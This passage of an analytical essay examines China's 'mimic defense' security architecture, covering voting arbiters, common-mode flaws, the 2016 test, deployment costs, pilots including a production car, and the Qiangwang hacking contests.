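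Errors in a common specification are harder to deal with. If a network protocol has a weakness, separate teams that follow it faithfully will all build products with that weakness. Garcia and colleagues found a flaw in the handling of TCP, the protocol that keeps most internet connections in order, that let attackers interrupt service on six of their 11 systems, including members of the BSD and Windows families. Another flaw, which affected three Linux systems and two Windows ones, let attackers plant false answers in DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses. The design of the DNS protocol is a likelier common cause than BIND, the widely used DNS program that Garcia and colleagues blame, because Windows had its own DNS server.

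The experiment with coding agents offers a smaller example. The specification did not say clearly how to measure an angle, and two methods that agree in exact arithmetic gave different results once the programs rounded their numbers. Ron and colleagues trace some of the failures to this ambiguity. Separate specifications might help, although Knight and Leveson point out that the same person wrote all the specifications in one earlier experiment.

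Wu's definition of endogenous security problems suggests he would reply that specification errors lie outside his claim. He describes endogenous problems as unwanted functions that exist alongside the ones a designer intended, or as functions that the designer hid from users. An openly specified protocol rule is neither, even if it is a bad rule. Excluding specification errors makes the claim easier to defend, but a company whose DNS servers give false answers still has a security problem.

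Voting also protects the correctness of outputs better than it protects secrets. To steal data through a path the arbiter does not check, an attacker needs to subvert only one executor that holds a copy. With the same 0.1 chance of defeating each executor, the chance of defeating at least one of three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single machine. Sending all traffic through the arbiter closes the obvious path, but subtler ones may remain. For example, if the arbiter waits for every executor to answer, a subverted one could encode a password in the length of its delays.

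Wu recommends keeping executors from cooperating with one another. He also says that adding conventional protections can bring "exponential" gains, but the paper includes no measurements to support this. Si and colleagues include encryption and fragmentation among mimic defense techniques. In their example, a system cuts a file into 1,000 pieces and scatters them over 1,000 of its 2,000 directories. This would hinder someone who copied part of a disk, but it would do less against someone who controls a running executor, because the executor has to reassemble the pieces to show a customer their own record.

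### Attacks by AI

Wu now presents AI as a reason to adopt his approach. In an October 2026 speech reported by Eastmoney, he said that AI was transforming the search for vulnerabilities and the planning of attacks. He proposed a "science of construction", in which engineers build security into the design and manufacture of digital systems and switch it on by default. At a press briefing in November, according to *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会将于12月初举行* (Shen, 2026), he said that threats to cloud networks, connected vehicles and low-altitude aviation were becoming harder to predict, and repeated his principle that "construction determines security". The organizers of the 2026 mimic defense contest added tests of common-mode vulnerabilities.

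A defense that works without a list of known flaws becomes more attractive as attackers find new ones faster. Wu's reported remarks do not address whether AI will also make common-mode attacks easier. The arithmetic suggests that it could, though this is an inference that researchers have not measured. Even if flaws stay independent, faster discovery makes each executor easier to defeat. If the probability of defeat for each of three executors rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance of losing the vote rises from 2.8% to 21.6%. At 0.5, three executors are no safer than one, and above that they are less safe.

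## What have tests, contests and real deployments shown?

### The 2016 test

The best-known evidence for mimic defense is a test of the first two prototypes, the router and web server from the 2014 project. According to Wu, the Shanghai Municipal Science and Technology Commission applied for the test in December 2015 and organized it after the Ministry of Science and Technology agreed. The commission had also assigned the teams to build the prototypes, so it had some interest in their success.

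Nine testing organizations, including the National Research Center for Information Technology Security, formed a joint team that worked from January to June 2016. Li and Yang add that 21 academicians (members of China's national academies) and more than 110 other experts took part at different stages, but they don't say how many of them attacked the systems.

The rules stripped the prototypes of other protection. The developers could not install firewalls or antivirus software, use encryption to authenticate users, or fix any flaw or close any backdoor once the test had begun. If an attack failed, the architecture would get the credit. Some testers worked without knowledge of the systems' internals and others with full knowledge. They also planted backdoors and injected Trojans, and ran comparative tests. The team had five questions to answer:

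- Can the system mask unknown vulnerabilities and backdoors?
- Can an attacker use an unknown vulnerability to inject an unknown Trojan?
- Can the system suppress coordinated attacks that rely on unknown flaws?
- Can engineers build it from hardware and software they neither trust nor control?
- Can it run in an environment that already contains malicious code?

The testers ran 204 test cases in 113 items and 13 classes. Li and Yang report that no attack succeeded in the six months. The expert committee concluded that mimic defense could by itself effectively resist threats based on vulnerabilities and backdoors. It also described the significance as "disruptive" for any country whose offensive strategy depends on planted backdoors and hidden flaws. Wu's group went further and wrote that the results proved the theory correct.

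Planting a backdoor was a fair way to test the defense against undiscovered ones, because the arbiter has no description of either kind and can only compare outputs. The result supports the claim that the arbiter can stop a previously unknown attack.

The strength of the evidence from a test with planted backdoors depends on where the testers put them. If only one of three executors has the backdoor, the other two will outvote it, so putting the same backdoor in two would be a much harder test. Even the harder test would not show how often independently made products share a flaw by accident, because the testers decide how many executors have it.

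The number of cases also limits what the test can show. If 204 independent, randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That would be a good result for a web server, but it is far from the "extremely low probability" in Wu's theory. The actual evidence is weaker still, because the testers did not choose their cases at random from everything an attacker might try, and some cases may have checked functions or speed rather than resistance to attack.

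The developers also helped design the test method. Zhang, Ma and Wu (2017), in *web服务器拟态防御原理验证系统测试与分析*, argued that traditional tests suited the mimic web server poorly and could not measure its security accurately. Their own method covered performance, compatibility, functions, conformance to the web protocol HTTP, and security. It used a form of grey-box testing, in which testers know part of a system's internals, with what they called a concession rule. The name suggests that the defenders give up some of their advantages so that testers can get past the first obstacles. This is a sensible way to examine the inner parts of a system. But Wu invented the defense and co-wrote this paper, and his chapter on the 2016 test draws mainly on the evaluation's own records. Li and Yang wrote for state media. To judge how hard the teams tried, an outside researcher would need the full list of attacks,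 including how long each team spent and what access it had.

### What protection costs

Early prototypes suggest that mimic defense need not slow a system much. *MNOS* (2017) applied it to software-defined networking, in which programs called controllers tell a network's switches where to send traffic. A malicious controller could redirect traffic across the whole network. The design uses several different controllers as executors and puts the arbiter in a layer between them and the switches.

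In experiments this lowered the probability of a successful attack but probably increased latency (the delay before a response) by about 9.47%. The English abstract describes latency as 9.47% "lower" but presents this as a cost, and the Chinese abstract refers to a limited added delay.

A small delay is plausible because the executors work at the same time, but much depends on when the arbiter releases an answer. Suppose each of three executors is slow on 5% of requests, independently of the others. If the arbiter waits for all three, 14.3% of responses will be slow. If it releases an answer as soon as two outputs match, only about 0.7% will be slow, because a delay then requires at least two slow executors. A mimic system could therefore have fewer slow responses than a single server, before adding the time needed to copy requests and compare outputs. The third output can still expose a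 disagreement when it arrives, but an attacker who controls the two fastest executors can get a false answer released before then.

Speed is also a poor measure of the total cost. Fu and colleagues divide the cost into four parts: making the executors different, running several at once, replacing them, and cleaning or rebuilding them. They assume that every executor costs the same to build, so the cost of a varied pool is

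cost of variety = cost of one executor × number in the pool

The company with five executors has to build five versions of its website instead of one. It also runs three servers instead of one, plus an input agent and an arbiter. The equal-cost assumption probably understates the cost of large pools. The first few executors can use popular products, but later ones may need unusual software that the company's staff do not know well.

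Wu considers rotating executors essential, and more frequent rotation gives an attacker less time. However, the company's cleaning costs rise in proportion to how often the system cleans executors. A scheduler that cleans one an hour does so 720 times in a 30-day month, compared with 30 times if it cleans one a day. Replacing executors can also delay users' requests.

Staff must also install security updates for every operating system and web server in the pool, and any update may change one executor's output enough to cause false alarms.

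In *Foundation and Cost of Mimic Defense*, Wu (2020) recommends the architecture especially for applications that need high reliability, availability and trustworthiness. He accepts that keeping complexity and cost down requires a varied supply of products and advanced development tools. A bank or telephone company may find the expense reasonable, particularly if it already runs spare servers in case one fails, but those spares are usually identical, so the company would still have to pay to make them different.

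The largest reported benefit comes from a simulation. In *一种基于拟态安全防御的DNS框架设计* (2017), Wang, Hu and Cheng, all from Wu's center in Zhengzhou, designed a mimic DNS service to stop cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false address in a DNS server's memory. They say DNSSEC, an existing extension that addresses this problem, remains difficult to deploy on a large scale. In the simulation, their design lowered the success rate of cache poisoning by about ten orders of magnitude, or a factor of ten billion.

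An example with made-up numbers shows how a model can produce such a figure. If an attack has a one in 100,000 chance against each of three servers and must defeat all three independently, its chance of success is one in 10¹⁵, ten billion times lower than against a single server. If it needs to defeat only two, the improvement shrinks to a factor of about 33,000. If there is also a one in a million chance that the attack exploits a weakness all the servers share, the improvement can be no greater than a factor of ten, however many servers vote. A figure of ten orders of magnitude therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the servers fail independently, and only tests on real DNS software could show whether they do.

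More recent work has added little about these costs. The results for the 2025 scheduling designs discussed earlier came from simulations, which can be used to compare schedulers but not to measure how much hardware or staff time a working system needs.

### From the Henan pilot to a production car

Mimic defense moved into working networks fairly quickly. On 13 October 2017, the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered a pilot in Henan, the province where Wu's center is based. Wu (2020) writes in *Application Demonstration and Current Network Testing of Mimic Defense* that the provincial communications regulator was to guide the Henan branch of China Unicom and the internet company Gianet in installing mimic DNS servers, web servers and routers in networks they already ran.

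The order also called for a summary report on how well the equipment improved security and defended against unknown attacks. The companies were to plan the work with the mimic defense research team, which knew how to install the equipment correctly but also had a stake in the outcome.

From January 2018, state-owned companies including the bank ICBC and the State Grid Corporation, which runs most of China's electricity network, began using the same kinds of equipment. Wu says this was "for demonstration purposes". Their use of the equipment suggests that it could work with existing networks and that large organizations were willing to try it, but doesn't show whether they relied on it for important services or ran it beside conventional equipment. The range of uses has since grown, and the *Summary of research on mimic defense architecture design methods* lists distributed applications and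 the Internet of Things alongside routers and web servers.

Two years without a break-in on a single mimic server would be weak evidence that the design protects it. Suppose an ordinary server suffers one serious break-in every ten years on average. It would still have about an 82% chance of getting through two years unharmed. Comparing 100 mimic servers with 100 ordinary ones would be more useful. The ordinary servers would suffer about 20 break-ins in two years, so if the mimic servers had none, that would be strong evidence of protection, provided that both groups faced similar attacks and their operators could detect break-ins.

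The arbiter's records could also help. Engineers could investigate whether each disagreement was a false alarm, a random fault or an attack. If a bank published these counts, readers could see how often the arbiter had stopped a real attack and how often it had raised a false alarm. The records would still miss any common-mode attack that made all the executors agree.

The newest deployment is a production car with an endogenous security system, which Wu and Zu Sijie, a vice-president of the Chinese carmaker SAIC, announced at a conference in Nanjing on 5 December 2026. Su and Ji call it the first such car in the world. According to Shen, the system is meant to keep the car's core functions stable during an unknown attack, without relying on prior knowledge of vulnerabilities. Guo Hui, a deputy chief technology officer at the car brand IM Motors, described how the model uses the technology.

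A car is a more demanding use of the idea than a web server. When a web server's executors all disagree, the arbiter can return an error page and the visitor can try again later, but a car traveling at motorway speed has to keep steering and braking whatever the arbiter decides. Engineers can add a simple backup that brings the car to a safe stop, but an attacker who can trigger the backup at will can still strand the driver. Endogenous security is also a broader term than mimic defense, so the announcement alone does not show that differently built executors vote on the car's steering or brakes. The announcement includes no test results, so the claim that core functions survive an unknown attack is so far a design goal.

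At the same conference, its host, the Purple Mountain Laboratories research center in Nanjing, signed cooperation agreements with Huawei, ZTE and at least six other companies. The agreements are plans for future work, but they make wider use more likely because Huawei and ZTE supply much of China's network equipment. Shen also reports three new research products: a platform for testing the resilience of satellite networks, a tool for generating secure websites, and a flight-control system for drone swarms.

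### The Qiangwang contests

Wu's supporters also invite hackers to attack the technology. The first "Qiangwang" International Elite Challenge on Cyber Mimic Defense ended in Nanjing on 12 May 2018. Its targets included the kinds of mimic equipment that companies had begun using that year.

The Nanjinger's *Nanjing “Elite Challenge” Tops for Chinese Cybersecurity*, which relies on Xinhua, reported that 22 Chinese and foreign teams made more than 500,000 attacks and that the system detected and blocked them all. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a co-sponsor, told Xinhua that several teams failed even after the organizers let them install backdoors.

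The detail about backdoors is more informative than the half-million attacks. That is about 23,000 attacks per team, far more than people could prepare by hand, so most were probably automated requests. A scanning program can send the same useless request thousands of times, which raises the count without making the test harder. A team with its own backdoor starts from a much stronger position but, as in 2016, the difficulty depends on how many executors contained the backdoor and whether the team could make those executors' outputs match.

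Later contests are harder to interpret because many hacking competitions consist of puzzles. Cary and Benincasa (2024) describe the two main formats in *Capture the (red) flag*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In an attack-defense contest, teams attack one another's systems while protecting their own. In a Jeopardy contest, they solve separate tasks in fields such as cryptography and web security, and earn points by finding a hidden piece of data called a flag.

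The 2025 final used the Jeopardy format, according to the competition listing site CTFtime (2025). Forty teams competed in Nanjing over three days in November. A team called Lilac won with 17,251 points, and the last-place team scored 651. The listing gives only each team's total and doesn't separate points for attacking mimic systems from points for ordinary puzzles, so the ranking doesn't show whether any team got past an arbiter.

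Silence from the organizers would also be weak evidence that no breach had occurred, because developers can learn from one without telling the public. Cary and Benincasa write that the contest helps the People's Liberation Army develop mimic defense, and that participants show their methods to the army and to Purple Mountain Laboratories. In June 2018, a month after the first contest, the Chinese authorities also issued rules requiring competitors to report vulnerabilities to the police and "other relevant departments", so officials would be the first to learn of an attack that used a new flaw.

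The prizes give skilled attackers little reason to use their best methods. First place in 2025 paid 30,000 yuan, a little over $4,000, and teams from 16th to 40th received 1,000 yuan each. The 2018 rules had discouraged large prizes. If a team knew of two undisclosed flaws in widely used server software and could make them produce matching outputs, using them in the contest would mean giving up something worth much more than the prize. Cary and Benincasa also note that contests of this general type usually rely on known vulnerabilities in a controlled setting, whereas Wu's main claim concerns unknown ones.

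The ninth contest took place alongside the December 2026 conference. Shen reports that nearly 600 teams entered the online round, 124 of them international, with foreign competitors from 31 countries. The organizers took all the targets from real hardware and software used in cloud networks, connected vehicles, satellite communications and drones. They also included large language models and autonomous agents to simulate a future in which AI leads both attack and defense.

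The final had six tracks and a separate design competition. Four tracks, including one for connected cars and one for AI, had "endogenous security" in their names, which suggests that teams in those tracks attacked protected systems. The other two covered low-altitude communications and small base stations for pre-6G networks.

The contest's added tests of common-mode vulnerabilities address the central weakness in Wu's argument more directly than another count of blocked attacks would. Shen describes the format and the entries but gives no results. The new tests would count as evidence only if the organizers published how many executors shared each flaw, what the teams knew about it beforehand, and how often a wrong output won the vote.
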